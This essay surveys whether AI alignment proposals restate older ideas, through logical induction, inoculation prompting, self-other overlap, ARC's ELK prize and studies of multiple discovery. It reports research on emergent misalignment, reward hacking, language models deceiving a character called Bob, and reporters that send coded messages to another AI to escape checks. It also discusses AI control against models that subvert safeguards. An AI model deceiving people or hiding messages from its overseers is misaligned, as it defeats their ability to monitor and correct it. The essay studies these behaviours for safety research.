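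*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at MIRI, 2016) proposed a standard for reasoners that need time to think. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a reasoner that gives the statement a probability of 50% will buy or sell a share for 50 cents. Each day, a theorem prover may add to the list of proved statements, and traders bet against the reasoner.

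Let $T_i$ be the shares and cash that a trader exchanges on day $i$, and let $\mathbb{W}$ be any assignment of "true" and "false" to statements that the theorems proved so far do not rule out. The trader exploits the reasoner if the possible values of its holdings,

$$\mathbb{W}\left(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\right),$$

taken over all days $n$ and all such assignments, have a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader risks a fixed sum for a potentially unlimited gain. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy a computer can work out in polynomial time exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists.

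This requirement has many consequences. For example, every price must eventually settle, because if a statement's price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at 40 and sell it at 60. A logical inductor must also keep the price of a statement that can never be refuted above some positive number. If the price sank toward zero, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, and so on, spending no more than $1 in total while collecting more and more shares. There would be no limit to what those shares could be worth if the statement were true.

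The argument has a clear precursor. Frank Ramsey, in an essay published posthumously in 1931, and Bruno de Finetti, in 1937, defended probability theory by arguing that anyone whose probabilities break its rules can fall victim to a Dutch book, a set of bets certain to lose money overall. But a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the reasoner has not worked out can build a Dutch book, so only a reasoner who knows every logical fact can pass this test. Garrabrant and colleagues weakened the test by limiting the bookmaker's computing power.

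Before logical induction, the philosophers Ian Hacking, in 1967, and Ellery Eells, in 1990, had asked for something similar, a weaker Dutch book test for reasoners with limited abilities. In 2013 Scott Aaronson argued that any solution would have to involve computational complexity. Garrabrant and colleagues credit all three, and also cite a 2012 learning algorithm by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock that treats market prices as beliefs.

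An even closer precursor to the mechanism comes from game-theoretic probability, which replaces the usual axioms with a betting game. A forecaster announces a probability, a skeptic bets against it, and then both learn the outcome. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) showed that if the skeptic announces a betting strategy first, the forecaster can always stop the skeptic from making money. Suppose a share pays $1 if the event happens, and the skeptic will buy below 70 cents, sell above 70 cents, and do nothing at exactly 70 cents. The forecaster says 70%, and there is no bet. If the skeptic would buy at every price, the forecaster says 100%, and the skeptic can't profit from a share bought for $1.

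Constructing a logical inductor involves almost the same step. It combines the traders into one "supertrader", adding more of them each day, and finds prices at which the supertrader would not trade. Vovk and colleagues had likewise combined many betting strategies into one. Both methods also require strategies to vary continuously with the price, since a trader who switches abruptly from buying to selling may have no price at which it does nothing. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends the result to forecasts with many components, which is closer to a market in many statements. *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution* notes that other researchers had made similar observations. Garrabrant and colleagues do not mention Vovk or Shafer in their account of related work, which they describe as only a small sample.

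Extending *Defensive Forecasting* to mathematical statements would still have taken a lot of work. In the older game, every bet is settled before the next round, but a bet on a mathematical statement may stay open forever. Some of the statements are also about the reasoner's own future probabilities, which can lead to paradoxes of self-reference.

Logical induction therefore addresses an old problem with a largely old mechanism, and its guarantee is the newest part. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They designed their algorithm to have two of them and proved that ten more follow. The evidence is entirely mathematical, and they call the algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it uses resources inefficiently and may take an extremely long time to reach good probabilities. Discovering it didn't require a new kind of AI system,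 and the theory of polynomial-time computation was available by the 1970s, so someone could in principle have found it decades earlier.

### Inoculation prompting

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) released papers called *Inoculation Prompting* on the same day. According to a joint announcement, *Inoculation prompting*, the groups learned of each other too late to merge their work, so they agreed to share a name.

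Both papers are about fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. If the examples show both useful and unwanted behavior, the model usually learns both. In inoculation prompting, developers train the model on these examples with an added instruction to produce the unwanted behavior, then use the model without that instruction.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to math problems, half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered unrelated questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. They repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" attached to the Spanish half. When they removed the instruction after training, the model reliably answered in French.

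The same technique works on more worrying behavior. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes become malicious in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this effect by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a strong instruction like this reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to between 0.2% and 0.3% in three models. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on coding solutions that all cheated by passing only the visible test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct code more often than it had before training.

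The likely explanation is that a model learns little from text to which it already assigns a high probability. Training raises the score of each correct word in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that word. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.02 without the instruction and 0.9 with it, the instruction reduces $1-p$ from 0.98 to 0.1. Training with the instruction therefore does less to make the model write Spanish in general.

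An older method is to label text during training. In 2019 Keskar and colleagues trained a language model on text marked with codes, so that users could choose a type of text by its code. In 2023 Korbak and colleagues marked training text as good or bad, then prompted the trained model for good text. Wichers and colleagues point out that methods like these need someone to sort the examples, whereas inoculation needs only a description of the unwanted behavior. Inoculation can work even when every example shows that behavior.

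Labels and instructions differ less than they seem to, though, because a label can apparently inoculate a model once the model has learned what the label means. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. A label worked less well in a similar test, in which an assistant called Alice wrote in capitals.

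*Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, November 2023) is stronger evidence against the claim of novelty. The researchers trained a small set of extra parameters, called security vectors, to make a model behave harmfully. They switched these on during fine-tuning, kept them fixed while the rest of the model learned, and switched them off afterwards. Vectors trained on 100 harmful examples stopped the model from learning from 1,000 others. The researchers also gave the same explanation, that if the model's answers already match the harmful data, there is little error to correct, so the model hardly changes.

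Neither 2025 paper cites Zhou and colleagues, and a search for "inoculation" or "prompting" would probably miss a paper about "unlearnable" behavior. Their paper shows that the central mechanism was not new in 2025. The new part is replacing the extra parameters with a sentence of plain English, which makes the method much easier to use. Both methods face the objection that developers must know which behavior to suppress. Other work had also hinted at the idea. The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment had found that it did not appear if the training prompts asked for insecure code for educational purposes. A commenter on the joint announcement noted that Vivek Hebbar had suggested a similar experiment.

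Riché and Warncke, who helped introduce inoculation prompting through their work on the paper by Tan and colleagues, now doubt part of the evidence for it. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026), they reexamined seven experimental setups. A model may tie everything it learns to text that appears in every training example, so removing that text can suppress good and bad behavior alike. Irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about bismuth, sometimes had this effect. Using thousands of rephrasings of the inoculation prompt restored the good behavior but often restored the bad behavior too. They could not determine how much of the original effect this dependence on repeated text explains.

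Other results suggest that the meaning of the instruction matters too. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on malicious advice and had an AI judge score its answers for evil from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 without protection and 31.6 when each training example came with one of three instructions to be evil. Random or neutral sentences barely lowered the score. But a single fixed instruction protected better than a rotating set of three, as one would expect if Riché and Warncke are partly right.

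The unwanted behavior may also remain in the model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculated versions of GPT-4.1 still gave misaligned answers under some harmless-looking system prompts. An inoculated model may also stop doing the wrong thing without learning to do the right one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) found that models that agree with users' mistakes rarely began correcting them after inoculation. A forum post, *we should study the analogy between inoculation prompting*, says that Anthropic still uses the method in production, although it usually does not eliminate reward hacking.

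The problem is old, the mechanism is partly new, and the method comes with no guarantee. Most of the novelty is in the setting and evidence. Nobody could have tested the method before there were language models that change their behavior when someone describes it to them. Such models became common only around 2022, so the idea did not go untested for long.

### Self-other overlap

AE Studio, a technology company, aims to find promising alignment ideas that others have overlooked and build prototypes of them. It describes this agenda in *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*. One result was self-other overlap, which Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) presented in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*.

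The method uses pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they are about. One says "You have the goal of stealing" some item and asks which room you would suggest to yourself. The other replaces "you" and "yourself" with "Bob". The model processes both, and training reduces the difference between its activations at one chosen layer. If $A_{\text{self}}$ and $A_{\text{other}}$ are those activations, each with $d$ components, the quantity to minimize is

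$$\frac{1}{d}\left\|A_{\text{self}}-A_{\text{other}}\right\|^2.$$

This objective contains no reference to honesty and does not reward honest answers. The hope is that a model that processes Bob's situation the way it processes its own will not mislead Bob, because it has no reason to mislead itself.

In the main test, the model and a burglar called Bob both want to steal an expensive object, and Bob asks which room it is in. Sending him to the room with the cheap object counts as deception. Carauleanu and colleagues also tried two scenarios less like the training prompts. The table shows the share of deceptive answers before and after training.

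| Scenario | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Gemma, 27 billion | CalmeRys, 78 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar | 73.6% → 17.3% | 100% → 9.4% | 100% → 2.7% |
| Escape room | 98.8% → 59.2% | 98.8% → 6.6% | 100% → 0.5% |
| Treasure hunt | 100% → 99.7% | 100% → 0% | 99.6% → 0% |

Asking the models to be honest in the burglar scenario made almost no difference. The training did not erase the distinction between self and other, since the models still correctly identified at least 95% of the time where Bob would think an object was. The two larger models lost a little general ability.

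The effects are large, but the evidence is narrow. Both the training prompts and the main test ask which room to recommend, so a model could do well by learning to name the room with the valuable object whoever is asking, which is a much smaller change than becoming honest. The larger models' success in the treasure hunt counts against this explanation, but every scenario still offers a chance to deceive Bob. The smallest model failed in the treasure hunt, so the effect does not always carry over. It is also unclear whether greater overlap caused the improvement in Gemma. The first measurement across its layers showed no change, and the researchers found a reduction only in a different type of layer.

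The idea comes from research on empathy. Carauleanu and colleagues cite two theories that people empathize partly because their brains represent their own experiences and other people's in overlapping ways. Studies have found more of this overlap in people who perform extreme acts of altruism, and less in people with psychopathic traits when they respond to pain. These findings are weak evidence that the method will work, because they are correlations in people, and a brain's response to somebody else's pain has little in common with a language model's response to a question about rooms.

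Researchers had already tried to give AI systems something like empathy. In 2018 Raileanu and colleagues had an agent predict what others would do by working out what it would do in their place. In 2019 Bussmann and colleagues proposed Empathic Deep Q-Learning, in which an agent imagines being in another's position so that it will avoid harming others. Both methods use the agent as a model of others, but neither trains a network to make its internal representations of itself and others more alike. Methods for directly editing a model's representations also existed, though not for this purpose. Someone who knew all this work would still have had to think of the training objective.

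The mechanism of self-other overlap therefore has the best claim to novelty of the three, though someone may yet find an earlier paper. The problem it addresses, deception by AI, is old, and the method is not guaranteed to work. Carauleanu and colleagues raise some of the main doubts themselves, including that a model might deceive itself as well as others, or learn to give incoherent answers to the training pairs. They had also not tested the method on a model trained to hide its intentions, the case that matters most for safety.

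Part of the idea could have been tested years earlier. In a second experiment, an agent that knew the location of a goal had learned to lure another agent into a trap. Training for overlap made it behave much more like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive. This experiment used networks with only two layers of 64 artificial neurons and an underlying training method from 2017, and the extra training took half an hour on an Apple chip. The language experiments were not possible until models could follow the burglar story well enough to lie to Bob.

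## How often do new proposals restate older ones?

There is no established figure for how often new proposals restate older ones across the field. To get one, someone would have to draw a representative sample of proposals and search the older literature for precursors to each. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* groups about 800 links under roughly 70 research agendas, but it does not record which agendas restate older ideas. The closest thing to a count comes from a prize contest on a single problem.

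### The ELK prize

Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for methods of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Entrants had to describe a way to train an honest reporter. ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, totaling $274,000.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced its contest in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, where it described "a large space of possible training strategies" and said it had explored only a small fraction of them. ARC later reported that most submissions explored approaches it had also considered, and that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. It grouped them into families according to the counterexamples that defeat them, and the main families covered about 90% of the 197 submissions (roughly 177).

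One family of entries relied on smoothness, penalizing a reporter if its answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little. Suppose a robber hides a theft by raising a screen in front of the camera and playing a film of the diamond on it. He tries this ten times, faster each time. The camera catches the screen going up in the first nine attempts, but in the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, so an honest reporter should describe them in almost the same way. A reporter that predicts human beliefs will report nine times that the diamond is gone and then that it is safe, and the penalty applies to this jump.

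The counterexample is a predictor that represents similar situations in very different ways. If the predictor describes the world in sentences, for instance, adding "not" barely changes the description but reverses its meaning. An honest reporter then has to change its answer abruptly, so the penalty may favor the dishonest one. ARC had not seen or found a definition of smoothness that avoids the problem.

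Another group of proposals rewarded the reporter for answers that helped a second AI system with a task such as guessing the predictor's activations. The truth about the diamond should help more than a prediction of what people believe. But the reporter can send the second system coded messages, for example by choosing among phrasings that mean the same thing.

A reporter can send more information by lying than by telling the truth. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no questions that people cannot answer, and the true answer to each is "no" 90% of the time. If the answers are independent, the true answers carry about 9 bits of information in total. A reporter that ignores the truth and uses each answer as one bit of a code can send 20 bits.

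Some entrants tried to block such codes by limiting the reporter to short, mutually consistent answers. ARC then needed a harder counterexample, in which the reporter hides its message in details that nothing else depends on, such as events on the far side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it gave these entries prizes, while simpler proposals in the same family got only honorable mentions.

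Other entries came closer to restating what ARC had already published. The original ELK report had considered penalizing reporters that rely on the predictor's later calculations, and several entrants proposed penalizing reporters that use too many of the predictor's activations. ARC was unsure whether such proposals deserved a prize. It found that the counterexamples to the two ideas were not technically the same but had "identical structure", so by the objection test the proposals were nearly the same as the old idea.

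### What the contest measured

The entrants all worked from the same report, with the same vault scenario and examples of bad reporters. In its rules, the Alignment Research Center also listed the known counterexamples, advised entrants that better training data probably would not be enough, and encouraged them to use the model's internal structure. People who start with the same problem, the same failed solutions and the same hint are likely to have similar ideas. The 90% figure therefore measures how often people given the same prompt converge on similar proposals. We can't infer from it how often researchers restate old ideas when they choose their own problems.

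An entry could also converge on one of ARC's ideas without restating earlier work. ARC compared the entries with everything it had considered, apparently including unpublished ideas. An entrant who reached one of those had no earlier work to restate. Such cases look more like independent rediscovery, though the shared report makes them much less independent than two botanists arriving separately at Mendel's results.

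The 32 prizes (16% of submissions) are not a reliable count of new ideas. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered at least $5,000 for any proposal that needed a new counterexample, even if ARC had already thought of the proposal. People could submit several proposals but would earn little more than the prize for their best one. According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, 25 people wrote the 30 distinct proposals in the first round. ARC also admitted that its standards were inconsistent between the two halves of the contest.

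ARC's contest offered $50,000 for an idea ARC had not considered that was either sufficiently promising or required a new idea to break, but nobody won more than $20,000. Several submissions contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, so the contest seems to have produced these smaller contributions more often than new strategies.

### Looking for new directions on purpose

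Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, tried to get away from the shared starting point with Refine, a three-month paid fellowship for people who might develop "their own radically different agendas". Adam Shimi, who ran the incubator, thought the field needed researchers who differed from one another. Shimi (2022) wrote in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* that he would not bet on any existing alignment proposal, and that no single researcher is good at finding every relevant kind of evidence.

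Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) reports that none of the five participants in the first group met the program's goal of pursuing their own, radically different research ideas. Two were pursuing ideas of their own, but these were not different enough from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training before working on alignment.

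Shimi blamed the design of the program. He had advertised on websites and chat servers popular with effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities that already supplied many alignment researchers. The applicants were alike in many ways as a result, and he saw no chance that the program would include a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected more strongly for people who could generate their own ideas and cope with independent research. Participants, he added, should have spent more time early on finding holes in existing models of alignment.

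The participants valued the program and published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, but Conjecture planned no further groups. Shimi had come to doubt the program's goal, because training people to find new directions leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to somebody else.

Zero out of five is a result from a very small sample. Even if each participant had an independent 45% chance of success, there would be a 5% chance that all five failed. Shimi was also writing only a few weeks after the program ended, and a new research agenda can take years to develop. When a commenter asked whether other programs had similar statistics, Conjecture's organizer knew of none, so there was nothing to compare the result with. An agenda that is not radically different from existing work may also still contain a new mechanism.

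AE Studio's search for neglected approaches produced self-other overlap, but we can't calculate a rate from this one success without knowing how many other ideas the company considered and whether those were new.

### Ten recent agendas and two old catalogues

We can also compare recent research with old lists of ideas. Bostrom's 2014 book lists four kinds of capability control and four kinds of motivation selection. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), Sotala and Yampolskiy surveyed proposals for dealing with AI that matches or exceeds people in general ability. They wrote most of it before Bostrom's book appeared and did not have time to account for the book properly, so the two lists are partly independent, although both draw on the same earlier literature.

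The table compares ten agendas from the 2025 survey with the closest entries in these catalogues. The entry on stunting is Bostrom's, and the others appear in the survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy.

| Agenda in 2025 | Closest older entry | What the newer agenda adds or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment: adjust a model by optimizing its outputs | Reward an AI for ethical choices and let it learn the rules | It starts with a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text |
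| Control: get useful work from AIs that may be trying to subvert safeguards | Mix in questions with known answers, and leave tempting "honeypots" where the AI must not go | It tests whole sets of safeguards against simulated attacks |
| Mild optimization: satisfice instead of maximizing | Give the AI goals that are easy to satisfy | Quantilizers sample from a trusted distribution |
| Assistance games: learn what people want despite uncertainty | Value learning, which assigns probabilities to the preferences people may have | It also covers assistants that can observe only part of the situation |
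| Guaranteed-Safe AI: show that outputs meet a formal specification | Formal verification | A "gatekeeper" can check the actions of a system nobody trusts |
| Scientist AI: build powerful models of the world that are not agents | Oracle AI, which only answers questions | The models represent their own uncertainty |
| Weak-to-strong generalization: use weaker models to supervise stronger ones | A chain of AIs from humans up to a superintelligence, each monitoring the next | The weaker model's judgments train the stronger one |
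| Unlearning: remove particular knowledge or abilities from a model | Stunting, which limits an AI's abilities or information | It removes them selectively after training |
| Debate: have two AIs argue before a judge | No close match | |
| Inoculation prompting: ask for bad behavior during training | No close match | |

Eight of the ten agendas recognizably resemble an older idea. This result is only illustrative, since the ten are not a random sample of the 70 and several were included because they looked familiar. The older catalogues show that an idea was in circulation by 2015, but not that anyone working on the newer agenda learned it from them.

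The objection test separates closely related proposals from distantly related ones. Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that a formal proof is only as good as its assumptions. Attackers have broken communication protocols that cryptographers had proved secure, because the real versions did not behave as the proofs assumed. Guaranteed-Safe AI faces the same objection, since a proof about a model of the world does not guarantee safety if the model is wrong. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* notes that this agenda requires a solution to the problem of ontology, which is much the same difficulty.

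An old objection to oracles also applies to Scientist AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought oracles would be a useful step but not a solution, because their owners could easily turn them into agents and would often have good reason to. In financial trading, for example, a system that has to wait for a person to approve each decision will lose to one that doesn't. A company with a powerful nonagentic model would be tempted to turn it into an agent for the same reason.

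Mild optimization has a stronger claim to be new. In an older proposal for an easily satisfied goal, the AI receives nearly the maximum reward as long as people keep a signal switched on, and they can switch it off if they suspect misbehavior. The AI then has little to gain from attacking anyone, but Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that it has a reason to hide anything that might look suspicious. That objection does not carry over to a quantilizer, because its guarantee does not depend on a reward that people can withdraw.

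Debate and inoculation prompting also have precursors. Those for debate are in complexity theory, which neither catalogue was designed to cover, and those for inoculation prompting date from 2023. Someone who compared new proposals only with the older AI safety literature would have counted both as new.

### Biases in the count

Well-known pairs of old and new ideas can show how proposals relate to their precursors, but we can't use them to estimate how often proposals have precursors. People compare AI control with boxing because the resemblance is obvious, and they have little reason to write about a proposal that resembles nothing earlier. Because the pairs are chosen for their resemblance, an estimate based on them would always be close to 100%.

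Missing records can instead make restatements look rarer than they are. If somebody tried an idea in 2005, gave up and never wrote about it, a researcher who proposes it today will appear to be first. A researcher who finds a precursor in time may also drop a proposal before anyone sees it, so that restatement is never counted. ARC did not publish all 197 ELK submissions, so outsiders cannot check how similar they were. Arb Research says it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that people can already write papers about.

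Some failures are documented. Bill Hibbard proposed using reinforcement learning to give AIs positive emotions toward people, but Sotala and Yampolskiy note that he withdrew the idea because such an AI could maximize its reward by modifying people to be happy against their will. They concluded that reinforcement learning was not a workable way to make advanced AI safe. A decade later, the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 people work full-time on iterative alignment, which often uses reinforcement learning. Counting agendas gives iterative alignment the same weight as an agenda with two papers, so the share of agendas that restate older ideas may be very different from the share of researchers working on them.

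Changes in how surveys classify research can also make old ideas look new. According to its *Methodology*, the 2025 Shallow Review split and merged many agendas and added a section on approaches that begin with many AI agents instead of one. Yet the 2015 catalogue already described communities of AIs that would police one another. Shallow Review also grew from about 300 links in 2024 to about 800 in 2025, partly because the field had grown and partly because, in its words, "We looked harder".

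The entries also need checking. A commenter from AE Studio pointed out that the three publications listed for its neglected-approaches agenda had correct links but titles that did not belong to any real paper or post, so readers could not have judged the agenda's novelty from the titles.

The share of proposals that count as restatements probably depends most on how broad the categories are. Sotala and Yampolskiy divide technical proposals into external constraints on an AI and internal constraints built into its design. All ten agendas in the table fit one or the other, so at that level none is new. The headings in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* are similarly broad, and one of them, "Design and implementation", could cover almost any method from any decade. With the narrower entries in the table, eight of the ten agendas have an older match. If a restatement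 must have the same problem, mechanism and guarantee as its precursor, perhaps none of the ten qualifies, although assistance games come close.

The ELK contest had the same problem on a smaller scale. One entrant complained that ARC had put a proposal in the wrong family. An organizer replied that it belonged with proposals that train the reporter to be useful to another AI, where the reporter can cheat by sending coded messages. The entrant explained why this proposal gave the reporter no reason to do so. The organizer eventually realized that he had been looking at a different submission by the same person. He agreed that this one seemed more promising than the versions that coded messages defeat. He suspected that a counterexample from another family would defeat it, but had not yet worked out the details.

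## Why do separate researchers arrive at the same proposals?

Researchers may have the same idea because the problem leaves them few options, or because they have read the same things and are searching the same small part of a much larger space. They may then publish it because they cannot find the earlier work. This last explanation can only supplement the other two, because it doesn't explain why they had the same idea.

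Separate researchers may arrive at the same proposals because the problem leaves few options, in which case frequent repeats suggest that few ideas remain to be found. But if the proposals match just because the researchers share a background, the repeats show only that they have searched one area thoroughly.

| Explanation | People with the same background | People with different backgrounds | If everyone could find earlier work |
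|---|---|---|---|
| The problem leaves few options | Have the same ideas | Also have the same ideas | Fewer repeats, but few new ideas to replace them |
| Researchers share a background | Have the same ideas | Have different ideas | Fewer repeats, and more new ideas if the reading is varied |
| Earlier work is hard to find | No prediction | No prediction | Far fewer repeats |

### Are discoveries inevitable?

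In their 1922 paper "Are inventions inevitable?" the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Well-known cases of multiple discovery include calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and the telephone (Bell and Gray).

Merton went further in 1961. He called a discovery made by one person a singleton and one made by several people a multiple. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, other people would have made a singleton discovery themselves if they had not heard about it first. For example, many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries were still unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again. John Hedley Brooke describes another of Merton's arguments, that scientists would not worry so much about priority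 unless they expected somebody else to make the same discovery.

Two years later, Merton qualified this by noting that historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. So nobody can say how many researchers it takes to make a solution likely. If funders support only one team to avoid duplication, the discovery may no longer be inevitable.

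A list of multiple discoveries also cannot show how common they are, because it leaves out discoveries made only once. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to count both. In structural biology, teams submit their results to a confidential database before publication, so researchers can see who was working on the same thing. Between 1999 and 2017, about 2.9% of proteins involved multiple discovery. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies that someone else reached the result first in about 2.5% of projects. Disputes at the US patent office suggest a far lower rate for inventions, about 0.02%.

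If a researcher abandons an idea and somebody else has a 2% to 3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that it remains unpublished after 20 years is between 54% and 67%. If the annual chance is 10%, this falls to 12%. Important ideas probably have the higher rate, because more people look for them. For example, the most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. New Things Under the Sun concludes that science has a lot of redundancy in its most important ideas but little in the details.

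The same may be true of alignment. Anyone who worries about a hostile AI is likely to think of locking it up, so many people could have come up with boxing. Far fewer would have thought of training a model to process "you" and "Bob" alike.

### The arithmetic of luck

Multiples can also occur by chance. Suppose that luck alone determines who finds which idea, and that each idea has an average of $\mu$ discoverers. The chance that exactly $k$ people find a particular idea then follows the Poisson distribution:

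$$P(k)=\frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}.$$

The table applies this formula to 1,000 possible ideas.

| Number of discoverers | $\mu=0.5$ | $\mu=1$ | $\mu=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 607 | 368 | 50 |
| One | 303 | 368 | 149 |
| Two | 76 | 184 | 224 |
| Three | 13 | 61 | 224 |
| Four or more | 2 | 19 | 353 |

When $\mu=1$, there are 264 multiples, more than Ogburn and Thomas listed, but nobody finds 368 of the ideas. Researchers can therefore produce a long list of multiples and still miss more than a third of the ideas. Discovery would be close to inevitable only if $\mu$ were about 3 or more, and singletons would then be much rarer than multiples.

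In *Abstracts 1-199*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton summarizes two of his studies of the chance model of multiple discovery, which Derek de Solla Price had suggested. In 1978 Simonton found that the Poisson distribution predicted almost all the variation in the number of discoverers in the lists compiled by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. He concluded that a large proportion of possible discoveries are never made. In 1979 he used 579 multiple discoveries and 789 scientists and inventors to compare chance with two other explanations, individual genius and the zeitgeist, or spirit of the times. Chance had the most support, followed by the zeitgeist.

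Under this model, we can estimate $\mu$ without knowing how many ideas nobody found. The number of ideas with three discoverers, divided by the number with two, should be $\mu/3$. If there are a third as many triples as pairs, then $\mu=1$. But the lists are incomplete, and Simonton thought they might greatly undercount multiples, especially those with few discoverers. If half the pairs are missing from a list but none of the triples are, our estimate of $\mu$ will be twice what it should be, and we will underestimate how many ideas remain to be found.

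A good fit would not show which model is correct, even if the lists were complete. Later simulations allowed ideas to run out, researchers to share their successes and failures, and some ideas to be easier than others. They all produced the same distribution of multiples, but the number of ideas nobody found differed between them.

The simple Poisson model also assumes that people work in isolation. *busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011), a blog post that applies the model to mathematical proofs, notes that this assumption was more realistic before email. Language or the Cold War had separated several of the pairs of mathematicians it discusses. The assumption fits alignment researchers much less well, because they mostly read the same few websites.

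### The same reading, the same ideas

Merton took independent discoveries of the same thing as evidence that distant scientists respond to much the same social and intellectual forces. His cases therefore support both the shared-background explanation and the idea that problems have few possible solutions. To tell these explanations apart, we need groups that work on similar problems but cannot read each other's work.

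The First World War came close to creating such groups. New Things Under the Sun describes a study of how the war split international science. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85%. Scientists on both sides had published on similar topics before the war, but the titles of their papers grew less similar every year during it.

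The Cold War had a similar effect on mathematics. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck for 20 years on a problem that nobody he asked in America could help with. When contact resumed, he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. If a field's problems determined its next ideas, neither separation should have mattered so much. But the wartime evidence is only indirect evidence about ideas, because it concerns research topics and governments at war want different research.

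One participant in the ELK contest, who had won a prize for earlier work when ARC announced the contest, credited part of an idea to a comment by Scott Viteri that they had read beforehand. They guessed that they would have been about half as likely to have the idea without the comment, and suggested giving Viteri 25% of the award. They believed that ARC did so.

The 25% comes from the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit that averages what each person adds over every order in which they could join. The calculation here values the idea at 1 if both people contribute, 0.5 if only the winner does, and 0 if only Viteri does. Viteri adds nothing if he joins first and raises the value from 0.5 to 1 if he joins second, so his average contribution is 0.25 and the winner's is 0.75.

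The estimate is a guess, and it covers only influence the winner remembered. Even so, it shows that treating two people in the same discussion as independent discoverers would be misleading. Viteri later won a prize for his own full proposal. If it had resembled the other winner's idea, an outsider could easily have counted the two as a multiple discovery.

Convergence also doesn't prove that an idea is good. Merton noted that scientists have sometimes made the same error independently. Most of the ELK entries belonged to families that ARC could defeat, so a shortage of working strategies can't explain why the entrants converged. More likely, only a few strategies look promising to someone who has just read the report. The convergence is therefore weak evidence about how many less obvious strategies exist.

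### Why nobody notices the earlier version

Publishing an idea does not ensure that later researchers will find it. Merton argued that an idea overlooked the first time has to be announced again, so rediscovery is not always a waste. The name ELK, chosen partly to appeal to people in machine learning, arguably gave ontology identification another chance to be noticed.

The alignment literature is unusually noisy. Many early ideas appeared in forum posts and comments, often under names that people later stopped using. The field also has no standard textbook like the one complexity theory students use to learn about PSPACE.

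The field has grown so quickly that most of its researchers are new. The equivalent of about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022, and about 600 in 2025. Including nontechnical work, the total rose from about 400 to 1,100. These estimates depend heavily on who is counted.

Growth at the three leading machine learning conferences has been even faster. In 2019 they accepted 9 papers on AI safety, or 0.3% of all papers. In 2026 two of them had already accepted 999, or 8.3%, before the third had taken place. About three-quarters of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019 appeared in 2025 and 2026. (A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, so the boundaries are rough.)

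Many of the newcomers come from outside the community that produced the older ideas. In 2019, 5 of the 9 papers had a known link to a safety organization or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The newcomers would also learn little about those ideas by searching conference papers. Only 9 of the 2,328 papers were about AI control, and 27 were about agent foundations, the theoretical field that includes logical induction.

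Patents provide some evidence on how much access alone would help. New Things Under the Sun reports that when the US patent office began to disclose applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted a patent, later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by only 5% to 15%. Most of the overlap therefore had some other cause. Inventors may not have searched, may not have recognized what they found, or may have copied it and hoped nobody would notice. Putting every old forum post in one archive might likewise prevent only a small share of restatements, unless researchers could also search it by mechanism instead of by name.

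### Does AI safety repeat safety engineering?

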